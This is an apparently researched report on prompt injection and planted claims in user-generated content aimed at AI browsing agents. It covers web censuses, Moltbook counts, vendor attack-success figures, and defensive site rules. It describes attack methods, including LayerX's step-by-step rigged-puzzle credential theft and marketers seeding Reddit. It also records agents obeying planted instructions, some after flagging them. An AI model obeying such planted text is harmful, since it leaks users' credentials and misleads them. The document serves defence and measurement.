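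Zhang and colleagues compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 genuine ones of the same length. The planted ones had lower perplexity because GPT-4o-mini writes smooth advertising copy, while Reddit users write with typos, slang and half-finished sentences. A filter that flags high-perplexity text would therefore have removed the genuine snippets and kept the planted ones. If the filter flagged low-perplexity text instead, the best of three methods would rate a planted snippet as more suspicious than a genuine one only about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An attacker could also evade this filter by writing less smoothly.

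For each successful attack, the researchers also measured how similar the finished poisoned report was to the clean report on the same question. As a baseline, they compared clean reports on different questions within a topic. On one scale, where 1 means identical, the poisoned reports scored 0.86 to 0.89 against their clean versions, while the baseline pairs scored 0.72 to 0.80.

This baseline makes the attack look harder to detect, because two reports on different questions should differ more than two on the same question. Comparing repeated clean runs of one question would have been a stricter test. But the attack would still be hard to detect, since it changes only a sentence or two in a report of about 500 words, and a real defender has no clean copy to compare with. Checking whether an independent source confirms that a recommended product exists might work better against invented products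 like Sol Azteca, though it wouldn't catch false praise for a real one.

Another option is to have a language model judge each piece of retrieved text. The researchers estimated that this would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls if it checked only user-generated content, and 33% to 61% if it checked every page. They did not estimate its accuracy. A small classifier would need less computation, but nobody has a labelled collection of planted and genuine comments to train it on. It would also sometimes discard comments from honest users who mention a brand. Zhang told 404 Media that planted and genuine comments are hard to tell apart by their content alone.

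*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes a defence called GEO Defender. It ranks suspicious documents lower when the agent selects its sources, then limits how the writing model uses any that remain. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the business of getting a company's content into AI answers.

### From the simulation to live products

GEOSTORM made the attack easier than it would be in practice by putting the planted sentence directly into the search snippet. A real search engine extracts the snippet's 25 words from a thread that may contain hundreds of comments. An attacker can improve the odds by getting a comment near the top, but can't be sure it will be quoted. The full-thread test doesn't have this problem, so its overall mention rates of 18% to 31% are probably a better guide to agents that read whole pages.

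The attacker also had four-fifths of each topic's questions when preparing the text, and the researchers held back the rest. Little tailoring to the questions can remain in 13 words, but completely new questions might still give lower rates.

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the models in current research agents. A stronger model might notice that a single Reddit comment is the only source that mentions Sol Azteca. The researchers couldn't check this on OpenAI's or Google's agents, because that would have required posting false claims publicly. The recurrence of pages depends less on the writing model because it comes largely from the search engine. It also appears in Gemini's citations.

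Other tests suggest that newer systems can still be manipulated. Zendel and colleagues' false safety warning, for example, often worked on Comet and Brave's assistant in November 2026. *SafeGEO* (2026) tested 22 ways for a seller to rewrite product information in 600 recommendation cases. The most effective put the seller's product in the top three in 83 percentage points more cases. Rewriting also made agents recommend products that broke the user's firm requirements in up to 64 percentage points more cases. These are the study's highest figures, and a seller who rewrites a whole source has much more control than a stranger who comments on a thread.

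The simulation also left out moderation. A planted comment has to stay online long enough for a search engine to index it and an agent to find it, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many comments would last that long.

### What moderators have seen

In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, but still allowed discussion in weekly threads. They said they made the change because companies were using the forum to influence the answers of AI search engines (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*).

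PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) gives more of the moderators' account. An agency posts a vague question that everyone has an opinion on, such as whether vitamin D deserves its reputation. Hundreds of ordinary members may reply, which makes the thread popular and AI systems more likely to pick it up. The agency then mentions its client's brand where it fits the discussion. These marketers create the page they want AI systems to retrieve, whereas WARP starts with a page that agents already retrieve.

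Accounts that plant comments are hard to recognise because their owners "warm them up" with months of posts on unrelated subjects, or because they belong to real people who post for money. Moderators told reporters that they rely on spotting patterns and worry about punishing honest members by mistake.

One moderator told 404 Media about a user who posted screenshots from an app called PepPal Peptide Dose Tracker and asked for advice about high cholesterol. After people had replied, the user edited the post to add a link to the app, claiming that readers kept asking. The moderator, who believes the app's makers were behind the post, eventually deleted the thread. A filter that checks posts only when they first appear would have missed the link.

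The moderators can see what people post, but not what AI systems do with it. They infer the purpose from the pattern, and their accounts don't establish that any peptide company changed an AI system's answer. Marketers do report success. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) says that Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM sells this kind of service, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of its Reddit posts within a day of their creation. She also said that Reddit had since removed some of them, and that the solution was to keep posting new ones.

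Reddit says its automated systems caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026, but it doesn't say how many they missed. Volunteer moderators carried out more than half of all removals in the second half of 2025, so whether a planted comment stays up depends heavily on who runs the subreddit. Marketers have noticed this, and Ahmed said some clients got into AI answers by starting their own subreddits.

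Tousseyn's company, OtterlyAI, which sells software for tracking brands in AI answers, tried that on the live site. It created four subreddits, filled them with 240 posts and used bots to add comments and upvotes. Within 60 days, the subreddits had received at least 474 citations in AI answers. Reddit banned all four around June 22, 2026, for content manipulation. AI systems kept citing the removed pages for nearly seven weeks, though gradually less often, until about August 8, when ChatGPT began citing Reddit less in general.

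## How common planted instructions are, and who plants them

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far. These attacks show that planted comments can succeed, but not whether anyone other than researchers writes them. Khodayari and colleagues searched the live web for planted instructions and found few, most of which the sites' own operators had written.

### The census of 1.2 billion addresses

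The researchers processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Running a language model on that many pages would have cost too much, so they searched for phrases instead. They took wording that earlier papers and reports had linked to prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", and swapped in synonyms to produce a list of 3,963 phrases.

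The search matched 27,860 passages. Many were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches, labelling near-identical ones as a group, and kept only those that functioned as instructions to an AI system. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight affected pages per million. An agent that opened 1,000 random pages a day would open an affected page roughly once every four months.

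| Who added the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Outside contributors, such as employers posting jobs | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users writing comments and similar posts | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

The 1.8% share for comments and similar posts makes user-generated content (UGC) look safer than it is. Job postings and marketplace listings are UGC too, and including them raises the share to 19.4%. Counting injections also gives a lot of weight to site operators, who can put the same line on thousands of pages by editing one template. One host had 1,262 copies of an instruction to send the user to a different site. Counted by host, comments and similar posts make up 28% of the total (81 of 285), and all UGC makes up 37%.

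More than half of the operators' injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page and browsers don't display. Commenters can't write to these headers, and agents that work from the page's text or a screenshot never receive them. The researchers also counted every header match as genuine without checking. Without the 5,408 header injections, user-generated content accounts for 35% of the remaining injections, and comments for 3.3%.

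Even so, a census of this size should have found many more than 220 if comment sections were full of crude injections.

### What the search could miss

Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawlers, so it lacks most social media. The census therefore provides very little evidence about Facebook or X, and probably not much about Reddit, which also restricts automated access. The 1.8% is also a share of injections, not of comments. Nobody counted the comments in the crawl, so the figure can't be used to calculate the chance that a given comment contains an injection.

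A bigger weakness of the phrase search is that it misses text in images, most text in other languages and any instruction that avoids the usual wording. It would probably have missed several of the most successful attacks in earlier sections, including Hossen's note about an unfinished access review and Zendel and colleagues' false safety warning. It also wasn't designed to find planted claims, so it wouldn't count an advertisement for a made-up restaurant.

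Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections try to override the model's task, and suggest that defenders target such text first. But many of the phrases they searched for were commands to do this, so a high figure was almost guaranteed. The census is best read as a minimum count of crude injections. A careful attacker would avoid the best-known phrases, if only because security filters look for them.

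Agents probably meet these injections fewer than eight times per million pages, because the rate was lower among the 10,000 most popular domains, which presumably receive a large share of agents' visits. The rate rose sharply beyond the top 100,000. Job boards and shopping sites, which depend on listings that outsiders write, had raised rates even among popular domains.

### What the instructions ask for

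To study the content of the injections, the researchers added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387. Some injections have several purposes, so the following counts overlap.

The largest group (8,894) is meant to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce rubbish. The most common template is a request for random numbers. Another 4,093 are meant to stop AI companies from reusing personal information or copyrighted work, and 3,096 are meant to expose bots. One job advertisement, for instance, includes an instruction for AI assistants to begin any application with "I AM A BOT". Site owners often use such text to defend against scrapers (programs that copy pages in bulk), but it can also spoil a summary for an ordinary user whose agent opens the page.

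A smaller group of 1,521 injections is meant to improve someone's reputation, including 1,040 that promote content or a product and 48 that promote a job candidate. Only 13, on 10 hosts, are meant to steal data. Nine of those are meant to extract the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and four to extract secrets such as access keys. At least one, a request for the AI to email its prompt data with a limerick about cheese, is partly a joke. None of the examples the researchers print is as elaborate as Brave's attack on Comet.

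Site operators also write to AI systems without attacking them. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, scanned 217 million web responses for the security company Signals Corps and found 7,959 sites whose headers addressed AI agents, with only 30 injection attempts among them. These counts can't be compared directly with the census because it counted every copy of a repeated header.

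### How long they stay up, and whether models obey

Many of the injections were old. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from three months before, 93.1% already contained an injection. The figure was 77.3% at six months and 65.8% at a year.

The researchers traced these figures back from pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so the figures leave out any injections that a moderator had already deleted. Injections looked less durable when the researchers reopened pages in January 2026 and found that about 34% of those in ordinary page elements had gone, for reasons such as expired listings and removed content. They don't give a separate figure for comments.

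They also tested whether models obey the injections they had found. They gave 13 models 100 different injections, each within its page, and asked for a summary of the page. The models received each page in four formats (plain text, HTML, the full server response and a structured snapshot), for a total of 5,200 runs. The three small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed the planted instruction in 8% of their plain-text runs and 4.2% of their runs across all formats. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed it in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%).

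The 0.6% is an average over all four formats, which hides most of the risk. On plain text, every group except the small models obeyed in 2.4% to 3.4% of runs, so all five of the closed models' failures must have come from plain text. The longer formats also seem safer than they are, because about a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the full-response runs ended in errors. In those runs the page was too long for the model to summarize, so they aren't evidence that it resisted the instructions.

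In six runs, the model pointed out the planted instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

The models had no tools, so the worst possible result was a bad summary. The test also used only text that people had already written, so it measures how dangerous that text is. Text written for a particular task can be far more effective, as Hossen's note was.

### What Google and Palo Alto Networks observed

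Google ran a similar search on several editions of Common Crawl and published the results in 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. Its researchers searched for known phrases, used Gemini to assess whether each passage was out of place, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, notes to guide AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site had text meant to lure AI readers to a page that never stops loading.

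Google's researchers also found a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Detections in this malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could represent very few pages, and it covers only three months. Most of the malicious examples looked like experiments by individual site owners, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

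Google has also seen injections on social media but left them for a separate study. Nobody appears to have published a count for Reddit, Facebook or X that is comparable to the census.

*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes more serious attempts. The most elaborate, from December 2025, was on a scam page selling "military glasses". The page contained 24 injection attempts meant to make an AI ad checker approve it. The scammers hid them in many ways, including invisible characters and text in several languages. Other pages contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, buy running shoes or delete a database.

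Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such text fooled an advertising checker in real use. It reports percentages of its detections but not the total number. In 28.6% of the detections, the planted text was meant only to produce irrelevant output, and in 14.2% it was meant to destroy data. Nearly all of the 12 cases it describes in detail seem to be on pages that the site's owner controlled. One is a personal blog with an instruction for AI systems to print the word "cabbage" five million times, which also appears in the census.

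Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools. The census also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of its injections. But this reuse could equally mean that site owners copy a popular line from each other.

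### Moltbook, where the readers are agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026. People set up the agents and can also post through the agents' accounts. Anyone who plants an instruction there knows that agents will read it, and some of those agents can run commands on their owners' computers. Moltbook should therefore attract far more injections than a forum for humans.

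Published estimates of the share of posts that are harmful or contain instructions range from about 0.1% to 19%, mainly because researchers counted different things. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) classes 18.4% of 39,026 posts as "action-inducing", but an honest installation guide could meet that definition. Keane's *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) first reported an injection rate of 18.85%, in a sample where one account had written 27% of the injections. The rate in a larger sample was 10.07%.

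Keane later found that the search program had been matching short keywords inside longer words. A search for "DAN", the name of a well-known trick for removing a model's restrictions, would also match "dangerous" if it ignored capitals and word boundaries. According to *The Substring Trap*, correcting three lines of code cut the rate across 207,391 posts from 9.87% to 1.48%.

Three other counts are lower, and each has its own problem:

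- Simula's *Risk Assessment Report* (2026), from a Norwegian research laboratory, found 506 posts with injections among 19,802 from the forum's first days, or 2.6%. Its authors, Riegler and Gautam, describe no manual check of these posts.
- 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, classed 3,378 of 228,684 posts as malicious, or 1.48%, and had a security expert review them. This category also includes ordinary scams. (The match with Keane's corrected figure is a coincidence.)
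- Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, flagged 15,915 attacks by pattern matching and labelled 3.7% of them prompt injection. That is about 590 of some 483,000 posts and comments, or 0.12%. But their main example is a post about a flaw in the voting system, which isn't clearly an injection, and they put hidden instructions in a separate category.

The 10a Labs figure may also leave out many injections. 10a Labs describes 1,884 near-identical posts that used fake system messages to instruct agents to upvote posts and follow accounts. They came from two accounts, probably run by one person. If the classifier had labelled these posts malicious, they should have formed by far the largest group in that category. But the largest group was a trading scam with about 6% of the posts, so the classifier probably put most of the campaign in other categories.

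None of these studies gives a reliable injection rate. Together they suggest a rate between a fraction of a percent and a few percent, which is hundreds or thousands of times the rate of affected pages in Common Crawl. They also show that one person can greatly change the result. The two accounts published 1,018 of their posts in a single minute, before Moltbook required agents to pass a verification test.

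### An easy channel that few attackers seem to use

Agents on Moltbook are also easy to reach through posts. Researchers at Zenity Labs published posts with links to a site they controlled, and within a week more than 1,000 separate agent installations had followed a link, The Decoder reported. The researchers only recorded the visits, but an attacker could have put harmful instructions on the site.

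This experiment measured how easily an attack succeeds when someone competent tries it, while the census measured how many people have tried, at least with crude wording. A low frequency doesn't show that an attack is difficult, because most people who could leave a malicious comment have no reason to.

Planted instructions seem to be much more common where the person planting them can expect a reward. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* reports that at least 1% of 200,000 real resumes from a hiring platform contained hidden instructions for the AI that filters applicants. That is more than 1,000 times the rate for web pages in the census. A job applicant can be fairly sure that an AI system will read the resume, and the reward may be an interview. A thief who posts on Reddit needs an agent signed in to the right accounts to read the post before a moderator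 removes it.

Planted claims can work on an agent that isn't signed in to any account, and Reddit's moderators already see a lot of covert marketing. So an agent that reads Reddit today is probably much more likely to come across a planted claim than an instruction to steal data, though nobody has measured both on the same site.

The frequency of planted text helps to estimate how often agents will encounter it by accident. In the census, about one page in nine million had an injection in a comment or similar post, so agents that together opened 100,000 random pages a day would encounter one about every three months. That estimate fails if an attacker chooses pages that agents are likely to visit, such as the few Reddit threads that research agents keep retrieving. It could also go out of date quickly, because posting costs almost nothing and attackers gain more as more people let agents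 use their accounts. For an agent that can read its user's email, how easy an attack is matters more than how common attacks are, since a single successful comment could be enough for the user to lose an account.

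## How often current agents obey planted instructions

Once an agent has opened a page with planted text, the risk depends on how often the agent obeys it. Tests measure this as the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Rates published in 2026 range from zero to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tests.

### Anthropic's browser tests

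Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures for browsing. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 1, 2026) describes 110 test environments, each built so that the agent encounters the attack. The attacker gets 10 attempts per environment, and a program checks whether the injection worked. None of the 1,100 attempts succeeded with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, while 29 (2.64%) succeeded with them off, in 10 of the environments.

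These safeguards, which Anthropic calls auto mode, work at two points. Probes inspect the text or screenshot returned from a page and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. A classifier then checks each action the model selects and blocks dangerous ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports results from an earlier edition of the test, which had 129 environments. All results below are for models that reason before they act.

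| Edition | Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| September | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| September | Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| September | Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |
| July | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| July | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |
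| July | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| July | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |

The last row probably explains a figure Anthropic gives to ordinary users. Its *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reports a success rate of less than 0.08% with Opus 4.8, on an internal set of attack techniques known to be effective. One success in 1,290 attempts is 0.078%, so the figure seems to rest on a single successful attack.

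When Anthropic first released the Chrome extension as a preview in August 2025, it reported attack success rates of 23.6% without safeguards and 11.2% with them. The company has changed the test since then, so the drop from 11.2% to 0.08% can't be read as a 140-fold improvement. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 did worse than the 2025 version had, probably because the attacks got harder, not because the model got weaker. The safeguards have clearly improved. They cut the rate by about half in August 2025 and by a factor of almost 400 with Opus 4.8. Some of that improvement had already happened when Anthropic tested Opus 4.5, in between, and measured 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

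The true success rate could be above zero even though none of the attempts succeeded. If it were 0.27%, 1,100 independent attempts would all fail about one time in 20. These attempts weren't independent, because each environment supplied 10 of them, so the uncertainty is larger than that. The model wasn't trained on these environments, but Anthropic may well have designed its safeguards against the same kinds of attack.

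When certain safety filters trigger, Fable 5.1 passes the session to an older model, so the model named on the product isn't always the one that reads the page. Opus 4.8 took over in about 120 attempts (11%) and accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks, so it failed in roughly 17% of the attempts it handled. Fable 5.1 itself failed in 8 of about 920 attempts, or 0.9%. Anthropic checked all the successful attacks by hand and rated them low in severity.

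These rates may not carry over to the next release. Mythos 5 is more capable than Sonnet 5, yet without safeguards it obeyed planted instructions about 30 times as often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from later in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of another generation on November 9.

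Despite its own figures, Anthropic advises Chrome users in its guide to avoid unfamiliar sites and "those containing user-generated content from unknown sources", which, taken literally, covers most of Reddit.

### What OpenAI and Google publish

Comparable numbers for other companies' browsers are much harder to find. VentureBeat compared the developers' safety documents after the release of Opus 4.8 in May 2026. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 had a single injection score, for known attacks that arrive through connectors (links between the model and services such as email). Google's documents for its Gemini 3 models had no injection results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that failure rates in OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 tests were low when the attack came directly through the chat and higher when it came through tools and outside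 content. An attack in a Reddit comment would arrive the second way. OpenAI describes prompt injection as an open challenge for the agent in Atlas.

The security company Gray Swan tests several companies' models on the same attacks. It built its benchmark from attacks that people submitted in public competitions, keeping those that worked on several models. The latest edition has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The scenarios cover coding, using software tools, and controlling a desktop by mouse and keyboard, but there is no separate category for browsing.

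In Anthropic's reported results for this edition, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeed 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the success rate is 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most others. On the previous edition, the rates against GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% with one attempt and 20.0% with 15.

The gap between Claude and the other models is too large to be chance, but the comparison isn't perfectly even. Gray Swan tested Claude without its injection-specific safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may include such safeguards. Anthropic also leaves out models that the competitors attacked directly, because the benchmark's attacks suit those models too well. That is sensible, but it shows how much a score depends on which models' weaknesses the attackers studied. Opus 5's rate at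 15 attempts rose from 2.0% on the previous edition to 4.8% on this one, which has nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

### Six browsers and a rigged game

In June 2026, the security company LayerX published an attack that worked on all six AI browsing tools it tried. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, describes how it works:

1. The agent opens a page containing a puzzle that rewards wrong answers, such as insisting that two plus two equals five.
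2. The agent plays along and accepts that the usual rules don't apply in the game.
3. The game's next task is to open a page called "/code" and copy the contents of a text box.
4. That address redirects to the user's work repository on GitHub, where the user is signed in.
5. The agent copies the login credentials it finds there and hands them over as its answer to the puzzle.

The six tools were ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's extension for Chrome. None of them flagged the theft as a violation of its rules. The stolen file was a harmless stand-in. LayerX says that OpenAI fixed the problem, that Anthropic's patch failed, and that Perplexity closed the report without acting. The other three companies didn't reply.

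LayerX's six out of six and Anthropic's 0.08% can both be correct. LayerX looked for one trick that works and found it, while Anthropic counted how often a set of known tricks worked, which by definition excludes new ones. LayerX's result shows that someone could break each product, but not how often a typical attack would succeed.

*AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that LayerX notified the companies between October 2025 and January 2026. The first tests must therefore have used models that are now several releases old, and the zero results above came later.

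The attack also ran on a page that LayerX controlled. A Reddit comment can't redirect a browser to GitHub, but it could link to a page that does, as the posts about the made-up refrigerator did in Li and colleagues' experiment.

A University of Washington study in July 2026 was similarly harsh about agentic browsers as a whole. According to Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn*, their added functions have made them insecure, and they could be sharing personal information. This is a useful warning about privileges, but it can't replace a measure of how often attacks succeed.

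### Starting an attack and finishing it

WASP, a benchmark that Evtimov and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, is closer to the situation on Reddit. Its attacker is an ordinary user of a Reddit-style forum or of GitLab who can only post there. LayerX's attacker, by contrast, had a whole website, and Anthropic's tests don't separate user posts from other page content. The WASP researchers ran their own copies of the sites, so no real users were at risk.

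WASP measures separately whether an agent starts to follow a planted instruction and whether it completes the attacker's goal. Depending on the model and setup, agents started to follow the instruction in 16% to 86% of cases but completed the goal in only 0% to 17%. The researchers called this "security by incompetence" because the agents often failed partway through the attack.

This protection weakens as agents become more capable. After Comet accepted the instructions in Brave's attack, it still had four steps to carry out. An agent that succeeds at each step 70% of the time completes all four 24% of the time (0.7⁴), while one that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes all four 81% of the time. Improvements that make an agent better at shopping also make it better at finishing an attack, so the completion rates from 2025 are a poor guide to current agents. The rates at which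 agents started to follow planted instructions are more informative, though newer models have had more training against injections.

Later tests with instructions planted in posts suggest that the gap has narrowed for some agents. The agents Hossen tested finished the unwanted action every time, although those attacks were short. Comet leaked exactly the requested data in most of Wang and colleagues' runs.

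### Why the rates can't be compared directly

Tests differ most in how hard the attacker works. Google DeepMind (2025) found that simple defences did well against basic attacks, and then tested its models with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps changing the text in response to the defence. Anthropic's browser test is closer to a fixed set of attacks. In the July document, Anthropic calls it adaptive, but according to the September one, the attackers developed their text against Opus 4.7 and Anthropic then reused it on later models.

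In Anthropic's coding tests, a stronger attacker raised the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93%. Gray Swan first trained an automated attacker called Shade on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. With probes on, the stronger version's success rate was 18.21%. It succeeded at least once in every scenario, with or without probes.

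| Model, with reasoning | Original Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong, since it practised on the same scenarios used in the test and real attackers usually don't know how their target works. That is a fair reason not to use 90.93% as a forecast, but the weaker attacker's low score wasn't evidence that Opus 5 could resist a stronger one. Nobody has published the same comparison for browsing, where auto mode's scores of zero come from reused attacks.

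The success rate also depends on how many attempts are counted. A per-attempt rate measures how often a single attempt works, while a per-scenario rate measures the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works. VentureBeat reports both for Opus 4.6, an older model, controlling a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

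If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − s)^k

where s is the rate for a single attempt. At 17.8%, ten attempts would be enough to reach 86%. In the real test, 200 attempts didn't get that far, because some scenarios gave way easily and others resisted nearly everything. Fable 5.1's 29 failures in the browser test were also concentrated in 10 environments. Within those 10, attacks succeeded in 29 of 100 attempts, and in the other 100 environments they never did. For an attacker this is good news, since a post that works once will probably work again.

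Some tests measure a product with its safeguards on, and others turn them off to measure the model itself. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 both ways in Claude Cowork and reported attack success rates of 0.08% with auto mode and 31.5% without safeguards. A company that builds its own agent on a Claude model may not get the safeguards that produced the lower rate. Even for someone choosing the finished product, the product's rate applies only if the same settings are on. Probes alone can be much weaker than probes combined with the action classifier. When Opus 4.8 controlled a desktop, probes alone lowered Shade's success rate only from 7.14% to 5.11%.

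Finally, the tests used different kinds of planted text. The closed models in the census test almost never obeyed the crude instructions found on real pages, but Zendel and colleagues' false safety warning often worked on Comet. An average over either kind of text doesn't show which text an attacker would choose.

### The expected number of takeovers

With a success rate and an estimate of how common planted text is, a company can calculate how many takeovers to expect:

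expected takeovers = N × u × q × s

Here N is the number of tasks, u is the number of UGC pages the agent reads per task, q is the share of those pages that contain planted instructions, and s is the attack success rate.

If a company's staff give their browsing agents a million tasks a year, all similar to the headphone comparison, and u is 2.1, the agents read 2.1 million UGC pages a year. That value of u is within the range for the research agents that Zhang and colleagues tested. Nobody has measured q on Reddit, so the values below are assumptions. The lowest, 0.1 pages per million, is close to the census figure for comments and similar posts. Ten per million is slightly above the census figure for all injections, and 1,000 per million is close to the lowest estimate for posts on Moltbook.

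| Assumed q | Planted pages read per year | Takeovers at s = 0.08% | Takeovers at s = 2.64% | Takeovers at s = 31.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per million | 0.21 | 0.0002 | 0.006 | 0.07 |
| 10 per million | 21 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 per million | 2,100 | 1.7 | 55 | 660 |

The three success rates are for Opus 4.8 with auto mode, Fable 5.1 without safeguards and Opus 4.8 without safeguards. In the middle row, a company would expect one takeover in about 60 years with the best protected of these, and one roughly every eight weeks with the least protected.

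The rates of 0.08% and 31.5% differ by a factor of about 400, but the assumed values of q differ by a factor of 10,000. So the result depends even more on q, which nobody has measured, than on the choice of agent. The top two rows are probably too high for the crude text now on the web, because these success rates come from skilled attacks. Many takeovers would also do little harm if the agent had no signed-in accounts.

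### When the product misleads

The formula assumes that agents read planted pages about as often as other UGC pages. An attacker has every reason to make that false. A more general version adds up the planted pages one at a time:

expected takeovers = r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + r₃s₃ + …

where r₁ is the number of times agents open the first planted page, s₁ is the success rate of the text on it, and so on.

Suppose 5,000 of the company's million tasks are about headphones, and 40% of those lead to the same popular Reddit thread, so agents open it 2,000 times a year. Suppose the 2.1 million page visits are spread over 500,000 different pages, and an attacker plants text only on that thread. Counted by page, q is 1 in 500,000, and the simple formula gives 4.2 visits to planted text a year. The true number is 2,000, nearly 500 times as many. At s = 2.64%, that means 53 takeovers a year instead of 0.1.

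The formula would give the right answer if q were the share of page visits rather than the share of pages. A web crawl can't measure the share of visits, because it counts a blog that almost nobody reads and a thread at the top of Google's results as one page each. The 40% is an assumption, though not an extreme one, since research agents often return to the same few UGC pages.

The success rate has a similar problem, because a published rate is an average over many attacks and an attacker can post one that works better than average. Anyone who can use the same product can try different wordings on a private page and post only the one that works. If such a person had found one of the 10 environments in which the unprotected Fable 5.1 was weak, s would be about 29% instead of 2.64%, and the 2,000 visits would lead to about 580 takeovers.

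Strong safeguards slow this search but don't necessarily prevent it. If each new wording had an independent 0.08% chance of working, an attacker who tried 1,000 of them would have a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so the search could take much longer or fail completely. Anthropic points out that testing on a live product also makes the developer more likely to notice.

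Takeovers would therefore tend to come in groups. Most years might pass without any, until somebody found an effective wording and posted it in a comment on a busy page, where it would work on many agents that use the same model and safeguards. A developer that discovers the comment can update its probes for all those agents, so the damage depends largely on how many of them read the thread first.

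## Choosing which sites an agent may open

A company can block its agents from opening some of the pages where strangers post, even though it can't stop people from planting text on the web. If a rule keeps agents off a page with planted text, that page's r in the formula for expected takeovers is zero, however effective the text is. Most vendors now provide settings for such rules. The right settings depend on the task and the agent's accounts as much as on the site.

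### Six steps for one kind of task

These steps apply to one kind of task, such as comparing products or updating customer records. A company whose agents do both should go through the steps once for each, because a shared list would let the agent that updates customer records read product forums.

1. List the sites the task needs. The easiest way is to have somebody do the task by hand a few times and then look at the browser history.
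2. Mark where strangers can write on each site, including listings, file names and other places that don't look like comments. Note whether the task needs that text. Someone comparing headphones may want the reviews, but someone checking a price doesn't.
3. Note the agent's privileges: signed-in accounts, saved passwords, files, and anything it can send, buy or approve. These are easy to underestimate. Microsoft warns that Copilot, the assistant in its Edge browser, can use the browser's cookies, so any site where the user is signed in will treat Copilot as signed in too.
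4. Choose a rule. The more harm the agent could do, the fewer sites with UGC it should open.
5. Set the default for unlisted sites: refuse, ask or allow. Nearly the whole web is unlisted, so this setting usually matters more than any single entry.
6. Name the person who approves exceptions. That person shouldn't approve a site just because another page recommends it. Li and colleagues' Reddit posts sent agents to a malicious website with exactly that kind of recommendation.

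### Blocklists, allowlists, questions and task limits

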